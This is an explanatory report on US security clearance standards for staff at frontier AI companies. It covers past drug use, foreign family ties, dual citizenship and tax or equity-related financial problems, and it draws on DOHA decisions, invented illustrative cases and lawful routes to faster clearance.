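SEAD 4 does not require applicants to go 365 days without cannabis before they can get a clearance, although they often hear that they must. Guideline H refers to use that happened "so long ago" that it is unlikely to recur, but gives no number. The DOHA Appeal Board has said it "never established a 'bright line' rule" on how recent drug use may be, and that judges must decide on the evidence as a whole. Applicants must report drug use from the past seven years on the SF-86, but they do not have to wait for that period to pass.

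The belief may come from agencies' hiring rules. In 2021 the FBI cut the time its job applicants must go without cannabis from three years to one. An agency can set such conditions for its employees without changing the standard for a contractor's staff. Still, a company that needs clearances from an intelligence agency or the Energy Department should ask its sponsor whether that agency applies its own cutoff.

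A year of abstinence is a reasonable rule of thumb. Suppose an engineer in Oakland ate cannabis gummies about twice a month for three years, took the last one on September 4, 2026, and signs the SF-86 on January 4, 2027. They report using cannabis about 70 times, say they will not use it again and attach a signed statement of intent. If an adjudicator decided the case that day, four months of abstinence after three years of regular use would be weak evidence that the engineer had stopped for good, and the adjudicator would quite possibly refuse the clearance or request more information.

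If the case takes the average 243 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, the adjudicator will decide on September 4, 2027. The engineer can then show a full year without cannabis, including eight months after vetting began. That makes both of the main mitigating conditions much easier to meet, but it doesn't guarantee approval. The engineer must also report the gummies on any new SF-86 until September 2033.

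Waiting until the twelve months are up before applying would usually be a mistake. With the same average processing time, the decision would come in May 2028, eight months later than otherwise, after 20 months of abstinence instead of 12. Waiting makes sense if the agency has a cutoff that runs from the date of application, or if the company mainly wants interim eligibility, which officials decide early in the case, when the last use is still recent.

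If the engineer ate one cannabis gummy on holiday in March 2027, it would hurt their clearance case more than the previous 70. They would have used cannabis two months after promising the government not to, much like the man who lost the 2025 appeal, and would have to report it.

### Psychedelics and ketamine

Psychedelics are popular among some technology workers, but the government has issued no guidance on them equivalent to its cannabis guidance. The Appeal Board tolerates state-compliant cannabis use because it treats cannabis as different from other illegal drugs. Adjudicators will therefore probably want a longer record of abstinence from a researcher who takes small doses of LSD to concentrate than from one who has used cannabis. Oregon and Colorado license psilocybin sessions, but these remain illegal under federal law, and the April 2026 order covers only cannabis. In the DOHA decisions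 that mention psychedelics, applicants have usually taken other drugs as well, so it is hard to say how much the psychedelics alone counted.

Ketamine is different because doctors can lawfully prescribe it, and many clinics offer it for depression. Someone who takes it as prescribed has not misused a drug, but should keep the prescription and treatment records in case an investigator asks for them. Taking more than the prescribed dose, or buying ketamine for a party, falls under Guideline H like any other misuse. Lawful treatment can still lead to questions about the underlying condition.

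### California's employment law

Since January 2024 California has barred most employers from penalizing workers or applicants for using cannabis off the job and away from the workplace. Employers also may not ask applicants about past use or rely on tests that detect only the inactive traces cannabis leaves in the body for weeks. They can still forbid cannabis at work and act against people who are impaired there.

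The law does not cover people hired for positions that require a federal background investigation or a clearance. This exception applies position by position, so an AI company can require a nuclear evaluator to give up cannabis, but it cannot require this of all research staff just because some of them might need clearances one day.

The exception may not cover a manager who asks existing employees about cannabis while deciding whom to put forward for a clearance, since those employees may have been hired for ordinary work. The company can avoid this problem by explaining the federal rule to every candidate and letting them decline without giving a reason. Those who go ahead then answer the government's questions on its own form. The state law also doesn't protect anyone from being refused a clearance, because a state cannot tell federal adjudicators what to disregard.

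### Whether the standard keeps out the right people

According to MeriTalk, Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland argues that federal cannabis policy excludes qualified people every year because it has not caught up with state legalization. Security engineers have long been the standard example. In 2014 James Comey, then FBI director, said that he needed to hire people who could compete with cyber criminals and that some of those recruits wanted to smoke cannabis on the way to the interview. He later told senators he had been joking about a real recruiting problem. The size of that problem is unknown because counts of refusals leave out people who never apply.

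Defenders of the standard reply that it tests whether people will obey a rule they dislike. Cleared employees must follow many rules that can seem pointless, such as leaving their phones outside a room or not discussing a fact that has already appeared in the newspapers. They argue that someone who will not give up cannabis for a job may not take those rules seriously.

This argument works well for people who use cannabis after they apply. They know the rule, they have a reason to follow it, and an occasional user gives up little by stopping. The argument is much weaker for earlier use, when the person had made no commitment and was doing what their state allowed. The federal government's position is also harder to present as a clear line now that DEA approves dispensaries. The 2021 guidance distinguishes between earlier and later use in roughly the right place, but applicants who have never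 heard of it may still rule themselves out.

Congress could write a clearer rule. In September 2026, Raskin and Representative Zachary Nunn of Iowa introduced a new version of the Cannabis Users' Restoration of Eligibility (CURE) Act. *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances* (Angell, 2026) reports that the bill would stop agencies from denying federal jobs or clearances because of past cannabis use and would offer relief to people who have already lost opportunities.

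A House committee approved an earlier version 30 to 14 in 2023, with ten Republicans in favor, according to Marijuana Moment's *Congressional Committee Approves Bill To Remove Marijuana As Barrier To Federal Employment*. The committee removed the bill's protections for current users, leaving only those for past users. A Senate companion would have forbidden agencies to deny a clearance solely because of past use and exempted marijuana from the statutory bar, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Committee Passes the DOOBIE Act*. Neither bill became law.

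A law that protects only past use must define when use counts as past. Otherwise, an adjudicator could still treat someone who stopped a month before applying as a current user, and the law would help least the applicants whose status is most uncertain. People refused clearances in the past may also be hard to help. Marijuana Moment reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected the 2023 bill to cost almost nothing, largely because agencies probably could not carry out the promised reviews with the records they had.

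## Foreign relatives, contacts and citizenship

Applicants can do little about where their parents live, whereas they can usually resolve a cannabis problem by stopping. In 2025 and 2026, DOHA judges refused clearances to several people who had done nothing wrong but had close relatives in China, Russia or Syria. Foreign colleagues, second passports and small bank accounts abroad cause much less trouble, provided the applicant reports them.

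Many AI researchers have foreign relatives. According to a count by the think tank MacroPolo, cited in Just Security, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China. Those who are not US citizens cannot apply for a clearance, but many who have naturalized will still have parents in China.

### What worries the government

Guideline B, on foreign influence, addresses two risks. An applicant may feel allegiance to another country and want to help it, or a foreign government may pressure a loyal applicant, for example by threatening a parent. Most of the recent cases concern the risk of pressure.

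Contact with a foreign relative, friend or professional associate can disqualify an applicant only if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or coercion. DOHA's Appeal Board takes this to mean more than the ordinary risk of having a relative who lives under a foreign government. The Security Executive Agent also lists these disqualifying conditions:

- ties that could set the applicant's duty to protect information against a wish to help someone abroad
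- sharing a home with someone whose ties create a heightened risk, even if that person is a US citizen
- substantial property, business or financial interests abroad
- failing to report a foreign association when required
- unauthorized association with anyone connected to a foreign intelligence service
- conduct, especially abroad, that invites blackmail

A spouse's family counts too. DOHA presumes that applicants feel affection or obligation toward their in-laws unless they show otherwise. An American who has never been to China can therefore have a serious Guideline B problem if their spouse has family there.

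### How the country changes the burden

Applicants with relatives in a hostile country have a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. The Appeal Board treats a country as hostile if its policies consistently threaten US national security, whether or not a conflict is likely. It has applied this definition to China and Russia, and Iran clearly fits it.

Relatives in a foreign country can count against an applicant even if that country is friendly to the United States. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026), the Appeal Board reversed a clearance for an American-born contractor employee in his mid-twenties whose parents live in Taiwan. His father had worked for an electronics company and his mother had never worked outside the home. The record covered past illegal exports of American military technology to Taiwan and the threat from China. The board also counted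 his four months of compulsory service in Taiwan's military against him.

Relatives in Israel can raise a security concern but do not automatically rule out a clearance. A judge cleared a software engineer whose sister had moved to Israel and served in its army, partly in an intelligence division. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02063* (2026), the Appeal Board sent the case back because the judge had not discussed Israel's history of intelligence gathering or the risk of terrorism there, but it did not say that the engineer had to be denied a clearance.

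Relatives in western Europe are rarely a serious obstacle. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, Hale (2026) noted that friendly nations have spied on the United States, especially in science and technology, but found no heightened risk from Spain because the US government offered no evidence of any. For clearance purposes, India is probably closer to Europe than to China, since the United States treats it as a partner. An applicant with parents in India should still be ready to explain their jobs and any connection to the Indian government or military.

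### What can mitigate the concern

The Appeal Board gives little weight to the argument, often made by applicants, that their relatives are too ordinary to interest a foreign government. The argument fits the first mitigating condition, which covers the relatives' position and country. But a government can still threaten a retired clerk who has no secrets or influence, or stop the clerk's pension.

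It helps much more if the relatives have left the country. They must already have moved, because the Appeal Board does not accept plans to move as mitigation. The software engineer's sister intended to return to the United States within a few years, and the board held that the judge should not have relied on this.

The second condition applies when an applicant has minimal foreign ties, or is so deeply tied to the United States that he or she would resolve any conflict in its favor. Evidence of deep ties includes years of residence, an American spouse and children, a home, savings and a career. Even a good record may not be enough when relatives live in China. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), an applicant and his Chinese-born wife were both citizens, had about $400,000 in American assets and were raising a disabled child in the United States.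 The Appeal Board reversed his clearance because of her family in China.

Contact that is both casual and infrequent can also mitigate the concern. DOHA presumes that contact with immediate family is not casual, even if the conversations are only about health and grandchildren. It has treated calls every two or three months as frequent.

Cutting contact with foreign relatives after applying for a clearance does almost nothing to help an applicant. The wife in that case had reduced video calls with her parents from every week or two to about once a month because she feared her husband would lose his job. The board gave more weight to the earlier pattern, since the relationship had not changed. A company's security officer should therefore not advise anyone to stop calling their parents, because doing so would be unkind and would not work.

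The remaining conditions cover contacts on US government business, prompt compliance with reporting rules, and foreign assets too small or routine to give anyone leverage over the applicant. They help applicants with foreign colleagues or bank accounts but do little for an applicant whose parents live in Beijing.

### Dual citizenship and Guideline C

A second citizenship or passport does not by itself disqualify an applicant. Under Guideline C, which covers foreign preference, the government must show that the citizenship conflicts with US interests or that the applicant tried to conceal it. The same applies to using a right of foreign citizenship, such as living in the European Union without a visa.

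Applicants can be disqualified for what they do with a foreign citizenship, such as hiding a foreign passport, using one to enter or leave the United States, taking a job with a foreign government or serving foreign interests that conflict with American ones. The rule on using a foreign passport covers only travel into and out of the United States, so an Iranian-American who enters Iran on an Iranian passport does not break it, though the trip itself will raise questions under Guideline B.

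Mitigating conditions include citizenship based only on birth or parentage, use of foreign citizenship rights before becoming a US citizen, and a connection to a low-risk country. Applicants can also offer to renounce a citizenship that conflicts with US interests, but they need not do so in advance. The Spanish-born professor whom Hale cleared still had his Spanish passport.

China does not allow dual citizenship, so a researcher who naturalizes in the United States automatically loses Chinese citizenship. This removes most questions under Guideline C (foreign preference), but not concerns about relatives, which fall under Guideline B (foreign influence). In *ISCR Case No. 25-00962*, Harvey (2026) found that one applicant's foreign preference concerns were mitigated but still refused the clearance under Guideline B.

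### Co-authors, conferences and work for foreign firms

Scientific collaboration is a normal part of an AI researcher's job, and adjudicators can treat it that way. The Spanish-born professor had been to China two or three times for the main conference in his field, most recently in 2019, and went to Taiwan regularly. Hale accepted that someone of his standing would always have foreign contacts. A former supervisor in Zurich should cause little concern, but one in Beijing who works on military projects and still exchanges drafts with the applicant makes the case much harder.

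Past grants need more care if they came from a foreign government, especially through a talent program, which pays scientists to bring their expertise to the sponsoring country. The government's standard evidence in DOHA cases about China lists talent recruitment among the ways China acquires technology. A scholarship that ended before the researcher became a U.S. citizen is fairly easy to explain. A current contract with a Chinese program could raise concerns under Guidelines B, C and L, and hiding it would also raise concerns under Guideline E, on personal conduct.

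Guideline L, on outside activities, covers paid or unpaid work for a foreign government, company or individual. The concern is that this work may conflict with the applicant's security duties. An applicant can mitigate the concern if a security office reviews the work and finds no conflict, or if they stop the work once they learn of one. In *ISCR Case No. 24-01091* (Harvey, 2025), an applicant mitigated the concern about a job she had left at a NATO country's embassy in the United Arab Emirates. She still lost the case because of her ties to Syria, where her parents and sister lived.

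An AI researcher who advises a London start-up should tell the company's security officer before applying and be ready to resign from the advisory role. The professor did not leave two Spanish advisory boards until April 1, 2026, almost three years after he applied and two weeks after his hearing. Hale accepted the late resignations, but resigning earlier would have prevented two of the allegations.

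### What applicants must list

Applicants must report far more on the SF-86 than will ever count against them.

| What to list | How far back |
|---|---|
| Parents, siblings, children and parents-in-law, wherever they live | No limit |
| Other non-citizens with whom there is close or continuing contact | 7 years |
| All citizenships and foreign passports | Ever held |
| Foreign property, bank accounts and directly owned foreign investments | Ever held |
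| Advice to foreign businesses, joint ventures and job offers from foreigners | 7 years |
| Foreign travel, including conferences | 7 years |
| Contact with foreign officials, except for routine visas and border checks | 7 years |

Applicants can leave out holdings in companies and diversified funds that trade on an American exchange, so they don't need to list an ordinary index fund with some Chinese shares. The financial questions also cover the applicant's spouse, and a separate question covers money sent to foreign nationals.

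"Close and/or continuing contact" covers non-citizens to whom the applicant or their spouse is bound by affection, influence, common interests or obligation, with no minimum number of calls or messages. A co-author who writes every month about a joint project probably qualifies, and so does a former supervisor who still gives career advice. Someone who asked one question at a poster session does not. Applicants who are unsure should list the person, since an unnecessary entry takes only a little time and they could lose the clearance for deliberately leaving someone out.

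The definition also includes non-citizens who live in the United States. At a company where perhaps a third of researchers are not citizens, an applicant may have to list close friends from their own team.

### One engineer refused, one professor cleared

In July 2026, Harvey refused a clearance to a 44-year-old mechanical engineer with an American doctorate (*ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, 2026). The engineer had come from China as a student in 2006 and become a U.S. citizen in 2022. He and his wife, also a citizen, owned a home in the United States and had three daughters. His manager described him as one of the firm's best employees.

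The engineer's parents still lived in China. His mother had been a hospital front desk clerk. His father, a former clerk at a government agency, had retired in 2007 because of a disability and was in poor health after a stroke. The engineer spoke or wrote to them once or twice a week and had taken his family to China four times since 2018.

Harvey called the engineer's American ties strong but found them insufficient. He wrote that the case had nothing to do with loyalty or patriotism, and that access to secrets could put the parents at greater risk. But he ruled in the engineer's favor on the allegations about his parents-in-law, former farmers who had moved to the United States and become permanent residents.

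Three weeks earlier, Hale had cleared the Spanish-born professor, a semiconductor specialist who naturalized in 2014. The professor had co-owned two technology companies with former doctoral students who were Chinese nationals, and had joined several Spanish scientific boards.

| | Engineer (refused) | Professor (cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| Close family abroad | Parents in China | Parents in Spain |
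| Other ties to China | Visits, a possible inheritance | Two business partners, conferences |
| Could he end the ties? | No | Yes, and most had ended |
| Years as a citizen at decision | About 4 | About 12 |

The professor had more dealings with Chinese nationals of professional interest than the young engineer with parents in Taiwan, but no family in China. Hale relied on this difference to distinguish the two cases. A business partner can leave a company, as one of the professor's had, but the engineer could not end his relationship with his parents, and a promise to do so would not have been credible.

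Hale was also generous about the facts. He wrote that the professor had "cut off all contact" with his former students, although the professor had eaten lunch with one of them in December 2025. A stricter judge might have given that lunch more weight.

People with close relatives in China have won clearances. Borgstrom (2018), in *ISCR Case No. 17-03488*, cleared a man with family in both Taiwan and China. Benson (2024), in *ISCR Case No. 23-01677*, cleared another who had a sibling and an uncle in Taiwan. More recent approvals seem vulnerable on appeal. Cefola (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 24-00750*, cleared an Army veteran whose parents live in Hong Kong and who expected to inherit a $350,000 home there, partly because the parents were free to move to Britain. The government appealed, and the Appeal Board decided the case in May 2025. The board has since cited that decision for the rule that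 a relative's possible future move does not count, so it probably rejected the judge's reasoning.

### An invented case

Suppose a 38-year-old machine learning researcher came to the United States from Chengdu for a doctorate in 2011 and became a citizen in 2023. She has an American husband, a child and a house in Berkeley that they bought in 2021. Her parents are retired teachers in Chengdu, and she calls them every Sunday. Of her 12 foreign collaborators, five are in China, four are in Europe and three are non-citizens at American laboratories. She also has $6,000 in an old Chinese bank account.

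| Fact | Against her | For her |
|---|---|---|
| Parents in China | Heightened risk; potential conflict of interest | Very little: weekly calls are frequent, and an ordinary job does not help |
| Five collaborators in China | Possible heightened risk | Casual and infrequent contact, if they only write now and then about papers |
| Seven other collaborators | Probably nothing, unless one has ties to a hostile state | Low-risk countries; ordinary professional contact |
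| Bank account | Probably too small to matter | Its low value |
| House, husband, child and career | Nothing | Deep ties to the United States |

Her parents will probably be the deciding factor, even though her collaborators will fill most of her form. Her circumstances are very similar to those of the engineer Harvey refused. Her parents' state pensions would weaken her case slightly, because Harvey gave the loss of a pension as an example of how China could apply pressure. If DCSA issued a statement of reasons and the case went to a judge, she would probably lose.

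She might still get a clearance without seeing a judge. DOHA's decisions cover only people whom DCSA would not clear, and nobody outside the government knows how many similar applicants DCSA approves. Closing the bank account before she applies would be sensible. Moving her parents to the United States would be most likely to help, but few people would uproot elderly parents for a clearance.

Her case would also take longer to investigate. An investigator has to ask how she knows each collaborator, how often they speak and who employs the collaborator. She grew up in a country that will not help American investigators, and her parents live there. DCSA's adjudicators have been clearing clean cases first, and hers would not be one of them. They may send her written questions and wait for the answers. A company that needs a cleared evaluator within a year should also put forward someone else,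 and should not make this researcher's job depend on her clearance.

### Refusals and delays

The Pentagon's 2017 letter showed that foreign influence is not a common ground for refusal. This is weak evidence about the risk to an applicant with parents in China, because most applicants have no such relatives. The government does not publish refusal rates by type of foreign tie.

Appeals have recently gone against applicants. In the first half of 2026, the Appeal Board reversed the clearances of the man with parents in Taiwan and the man with a Chinese-born wife, and sent back the case involving Israel. It also upheld the refusal of a clearance to an engineer with a mother and six siblings in Russia (Harvey 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-00963*). He had renewed his Russian passport in 2024 so that he could reach his mother quickly if she fell ill. These four cases are not a fair sample, since the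 government chooses which of its losses to appeal, but they suggest that applicants with relatives in a high-risk place can win before a judge and still lose on appeal.

Contested cases are also very slow:

| Applicant | Days from form to statement of reasons | Days from form to judge's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with parents in China | 310 | 565 |
| Applicant with family in Syria | 363 | 727 |
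| Engineer with family in Russia | 504 | 708 |
| Spanish-born professor | 738 | 1,060 |
| Applicant with at least 55 contacts | 1,009 | 1,327 |

The last row comes from *ISCR Case No. 25-00460* (Cefola, 2026), a decision refusing a clearance to someone with "close and/or continuing" ties to at least 55 people born in China or Taiwan. All five applicants waited longer for a statement of reasons than the 243 days the average contractor waits for a Top Secret decision. The two with the most professional contacts or business ties waited longest. Five contested cases cannot show how long an ordinary applicant with foreign ties will wait, but they are consistent with each extra contact adding work.

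The government shutdown in late 2025 also delayed the original decision in the Taiwan case, because DOHA furloughed its judges. The furlough accounted for only six weeks of a wait that had lasted more than two and a half years since the statement of reasons.

### Whether the standard is biased by national origin

SEAD 4 forbids discrimination by national origin, and the recent cases broadly follow that rule. Judges look at where an applicant's relatives live rather than where the applicant was born. The young man with parents in Taiwan lost his case even though he was born in the United States, and the professor who won was born abroad.

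In practice, foreign family ties are hard to separate from national origin. An American who grew up in Shanghai will usually face the very heavy burden, while one whose family has lived in Ohio for a century almost never will. Good conduct does not remove the burden, and the Appeal Board often says that the applicant's character is not an issue, which leaves the applicant with nothing to improve. Just Security proposes that AI companies judge their foreign employees by their contacts and conduct instead of by nationality. Guideline B does consider contacts, but good conduct hardly matters when those contacts are parents in China.

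The government has serious reasons for concern. According to the evidence that Harvey accepted, about 80 percent of federal economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60 percent of trade secret theft cases have some connection to China. China aims to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, so a researcher at a frontier AI company is an obvious target.

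These figures show that China benefits from much of the espionage that prosecutors find, but not how often a naturalized citizen with parents in China gives in to pressure, which is the question in a clearance case. Some of the defendants were Chinese nationals, and others were American service members. Prosecutors also find more cases where they look harder, as they did under the Justice Department's China Initiative from 2018 to 2022. But a threat against a parent may never come to light, so prosecutions could understate the danger.

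The record justifies close scrutiny of family ties to China, especially for access to nuclear weapons data. It gives weaker support for refusing nearly every applicant with parents in China whose case reaches a judge, regardless of what information they would have access to. DCSA does not currently allow conditional grants under Guideline B, but it could introduce them for some of these applicants, limiting them to less sensitive work and setting conditions such as reporting every trip and any unusual approach to their families.

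## Debts, taxes and company shares

Finances were the main issue in the contested clearance cases that DOHA published in 2025, as in earlier years. ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons Security Clearances Were Denied and Revoked in 2024* (2025) found the same in the 624 cases from 2024. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials for the First Quarter of 2018* counted 150 cases, 100 of which involved finances.

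For staff at frontier AI companies, complicated finances are a more likely problem than poverty, because much of their pay comes as company shares. Shares can leave an employee with a large tax bill in a year when they have little cash, and with a tax return they are tempted to put off.

### What Guideline F covers

Guideline F, on financial considerations, addresses two main risks. Someone deep in debt may sell secrets or commit other crimes to raise money. Someone who doesn't pay what they owe may also have poor judgment or little respect for rules, which could lead them to mishandle classified information. The second risk explains why applicants with high incomes lose cases when they could have paid their debts but didn't.

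The Security Executive Agent also treats wealth with no known source as a concern, since it may come from crime, including espionage.

| Problem | What can disqualify | What can mitigate |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Being unable or unwilling to pay; a history of missed obligations; spending beyond one's means | A cause largely outside the person's control, if they acted responsibly; good-faith repayment; counseling that is working; a documented dispute over the debt |
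| Tax | Failing to file a return or pay income tax; filing a fraudulent return | An arrangement with the tax authority that the person is keeping |
| Gambling | Borrowing to gamble or to pay gambling debts; hiding losses | Counseling and repayment |
| Unexplained wealth | A lifestyle, rise in net worth or money transfers that do not fit known legal income | Proof of a legal source |
| Financial dishonesty | Embezzlement, expense fraud, deceptive loan applications | Mainly the passage of time |

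Layoffs, divorce, medical emergencies and identity theft can all count as causes of financial problems outside an applicant's control. The applicant must also have acted responsibly afterwards, and applicants often fail to meet this second requirement.

### How shares lead to tax trouble

A stock option is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. If an engineer exercises an option, buying shares for $2 that are now worth $50, the $48 gain on each share usually counts as pay. The employer withholds federal tax, often at a flat 22 percent, though the engineer's top rate may be 37 percent. With incentive stock options, which get special tax treatment, the employer withholds nothing. But the gain can trigger the alternative minimum tax, a second calculation that disallows some tax breaks. In both cases the engineer may owe a large sum the following April, and if the company is private,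 they may have no way to sell shares to pay it.

DOHA's Appeal Board is unsympathetic to applicants who say a tax bill surprised them. In a 2024 appeal, it held that failing to have enough tax withheld, or to make the required quarterly payments, was by its nature within the applicant's control. It is therefore safer to set aside cash for the tax before a large option exercise.

Complicated returns also lead people to file late. In *ISCR Case No. 15-05820*, Hess (2019) refused a clearance to a software engineer whose employer had issued stock options and then sent him an incorrect tax form. The correction took several years, and he did not file while he waited. He also believed that someone due a refund had three years to file. He prepared his own returns because he feared that hackers would target an accountant. He spent about 440 hours on his 2014 taxes and made an error of about $90.

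Hess accepted that the employer's mistake was outside the applicant's control but found that the applicant had not acted responsibly. An extension gave him until October 2017 to file his 2016 federal return, though not more time to pay. He missed the October deadline too and filed more than a month after the date of the statement of reasons.

Applicants who filed tax returns late can still get a clearance. Murphy (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 24-01185*, granted one to a systems engineer earning almost $160,000 who had filed several years of returns late. His accountant had died, leaving clients' papers in disorder. Most of the returns produced refunds, and he paid about $11,000 for the two years in which he owed tax. He had begun filing the missing federal returns before he applied for the clearance, and he finished the state returns four months before the statement of reasons was issued. Murphy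 notes that the Appeal Board does not accept "no harm, no foul" as an answer to late filing, so the refunds alone would not have been enough.

Applicants sometimes confuse how far back they must file tax returns with how far back they must report missed ones on the SF-86. According to *Unfiled Taxes and Your Clearance*, a guide on a recruiting site, the IRS normally enforces filing for the last six years, while the SF-86 covers the last seven. An engineer who has satisfied the IRS may still have a missed year to report. Adjudicators have no fixed limit on how far back they can look.

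### Two high earners with tax debts

Borgstrom (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00273*, and Curry (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 24-01243*, reached opposite results for applicants with unusually high incomes.

| | Program manager (refused) | Cybersecurity worker (cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Over $500,000 in several years | $411,000 from two jobs |
| Federal tax debt | $1,343,171 | $43,728 |
| Share paid by the hearing | About 3 percent | Nearly 80 percent |
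| Main cause | Carelessness and overspending | A long divorce and a temporary pay cut |
| Late federal returns alleged | Seven years | None |

The manager disclosed his unfiled returns on his form in April 2023 and hired a tax attorney that summer. But he made no payments until August 2025, after the statement of reasons. He then paid $7,344 a month for six months. At that rate, clearing the debt would have taken more than 15 years, even without further interest. He had spent his money on golf club memberships and expensive sporting events, and he kept skipping his quarterly tax payments after he applied. Borgstrom gave him some credit for the payment plan but still had doubts about his judgment.

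The cybersecurity worker had also spent freely, borrowing about $150,000 for two luxury vehicles while he owed the tax, and he too made most of his payments after the statement of reasons. Curry held that he had not acted responsibly enough to rely on the divorce as mitigation. He won because he had dealt with nearly everything he owed and had experts helping him manage the rest. The decision was fairly generous, since the remaining balance of $12,853 was 29 percent of the original debt. The "nearly 80 percent" figure therefore probably excludes interest and penalties.

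Together, these decisions suggest that a high income helps applicants only if they use it to pay what they owe. The manager was candid on the form, but that was not enough.

### A married couple with the same tax debt

Two DOHA judges reached opposite decisions on a husband and wife who had filed joint returns and owed the same back taxes. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00626*, Dorsey (2026) cleared the wife on April 2. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00742*, Harvey (2026) refused clearance to the husband, a cybersecurity manager, on May 26.

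The couple's tax trouble began when a preparer listed their gifts to their church as business expenses. The IRS audited the returns and disallowed all the deductions for the husband's business. The couple hired an adviser, who died in 2020, and then paid about $18,000 to a firm that achieved little. In August and September 2025 they paid the IRS $75,000 that they had borrowed against their home. They had filed amended returns for the three audited years, but the IRS had not accepted the amended returns by the time of either hearing.

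Dorsey found that the wife had acted in good faith before her clearance was at risk, because he counted the couple's efforts from 2019, when they learned of the audit and sought help. Harvey gave more weight to when they paid, which was after DCSA had begun asking about the debt. He also held that the husband, who had run a business for more than 15 years, should have checked his returns and had enough tax withheld.

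The husband was more to blame because he handled the taxes, which justifies some difference. But Dorsey had criticized the wife for leaving everything to him, and her statement of reasons alleged a larger debt than his, about $274,000 compared with $181,000. The two cases are better evidence of inconsistency than most because they involved the same debt, advisers and payments.

### An invented case: $180,000 and a payment plan

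Suppose an unmarried engineer earning $300,000 exercises incentive stock options in November 2025, with a paper gain of about $620,000. The alternative minimum tax adds roughly $180,000 to her federal bill. Her company is private and does not let her sell the shares. She files her return on time in April 2026, and in June the IRS agrees to let her pay $5,000 a month, starting on July 15.

Her first six payments would cut her debt by about $21,000, and the other $9,000 or so would go to interest and penalties. This assumes interest of 7 percent a year and a late-payment penalty of 0.25 percent a month, the reduced rate for people who filed on time and have a payment plan.

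| | July 1, 2026: no payments yet | January 4, 2027: six payments |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $0 | $30,000 |
| Still owed | $180,000 | About $159,000 |
| Tax arrangement | Agreed, but she has not had to keep it yet | Agreed and kept |
| Good-faith repayment | A promise | Six months of bank records |
| Likely view of an adjudicator | Unresolved; more questions, perhaps a statement of reasons | A reasonable case for approval |

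If she signs her SF-86 in January 2027, she must report that she did not pay the tax on time, even though she has a payment plan. If her Top Secret decision takes the average 243 days, it would come on September 4. By then she would have made 14 payments totaling $70,000 and would still owe about $128,000.

Six payments were not enough for Borgstrom's program manager, so that number does not guarantee a clearance. The engineer's case is stronger because she filed on time, started paying before she applied and has a plan that will clear the debt in about three and a half years. However, she chose to exercise the options, so she cannot easily blame events outside her control. She should keep a copy of the company's rules on selling shares to show why she could not pay at once despite owning so much stock. If the company later allows sales, paying off the whole debt would be better than continuing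 with the plan, and buying a new car would look bad.

She also needs to pay the current year's tax on time, because a second unpaid bill would suggest a habit. If the adjudicator still has doubts, DCSA can grant eligibility on conditions, such as regular proof of payment, which it can do for financial concerns and some others.

### Cryptocurrency and sudden wealth

Owning cryptocurrency does not by itself disqualify anyone from a clearance. According to Hakamaa, Defense Department guidance from 2021 requires clearance holders to report wallets at foreign exchanges and coins that a foreign state backs, hosts or manages. He reads the guidance as tacit approval of holdings in the United States.

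Tax is the greater danger, because exchanging one cryptocurrency for another counts as a sale. An engineer who traded often in 2021 may have made taxable gains without moving dollars into a bank account. ClearanceJobs' *IRS on the Prowl for Crypto Tax Cheats* (2021) describes how the IRS went to court to make cryptocurrency exchanges identify their customers. Applicants who find unreported gains should amend their returns before they sign the SF-86, since a correction made after an investigator asks will earn much less credit.

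Sudden wealth from company shares is easier to handle. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in a tender offer, a sale in which investors buy shares from a private company's employees. The money could look suspicious beside a salary of $300,000, but a legal source of income is a mitigating condition. The researcher should keep the option or share grant, the sale statement, the bank record of the deposit and the tax return reporting the gain. These records also help later, because automated checks continue after the government grants the clearance.

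### Shares and temporary government posts

Owning shares in an American AI company does not bar a person from holding a clearance, and Guideline F does not list it as a concern. The belief that such shares are disqualifying probably comes from the separate conflict-of-interest rules for people who work for the government.

Section 208 of Title 18, a criminal law, forbids federal employees to take part personally and substantially in official matters that would affect their own financial interests. It covers an AI company's engineer if an agency appoints them as a special government employee, someone who works for the government no more than 130 days in any 365, but not if they only attend a classified briefing as the company's employee.

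Suppose an agency appoints a cleared evaluator for 60 days to advise on whether to restrict her employer's model. Her clearance lets her read the intelligence, but she cannot give the advice while she holds unvested shares in the company unless the agency grants a waiver. Selling the shares would not be enough if she still worked for the company, because the law also treats her employer's financial interests as hers.

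LawAI lists stock options, restricted stock and profit participation units among the holdings that can create such conflicts, and warns that few experts will want to sell them for a short appointment. Selling is even less attractive because special government employees, unlike most regular federal employees, cannot defer the capital gains tax when they must sell to avoid a conflict. Many private shares and unvested options cannot be sold at all. An agency that wants these experts in a crisis, including through LawAI's proposed reserve corps, would have to settle their clearances, waivers and the limits of each person's work in advance.

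## Lawful ways to shorten the wait

A wait of 243 days for a Top Secret decision is too long for a company that has just found a hazard in one of its models. The law provides faster routes, but most either give access to less information than a full clearance or are open only to people the government has already vetted.

| Route | Legal basis | Typical time | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim eligibility | Part 117 and SEAD 8 | No official figure for contractors; probably a few weeks | Applicants with an unresolved issue; most nuclear weapons data; usually SCI |
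| Temporary access to a higher level | Executive Order 12968 | Depends on the agency | People with no clearance to build on; needs longer than 180 days |
| Emergency disclosure | Executive Order 13526 | Potentially hours | Anything short of an imminent threat |
| Reciprocity | SEAD 7 | 2 days inside the Department of War; elsewhere the limit is 5 working days | A missing polygraph, a new concern or a higher level |
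| Priority handling | The agency's discretion | Saves weeks rather than months | Cases that then wait for an adjudicator |
| Homeland Security's private-sector program | Executive Order 13549 | No published figure | Information above Secret, in most cases |

### Interim eligibility

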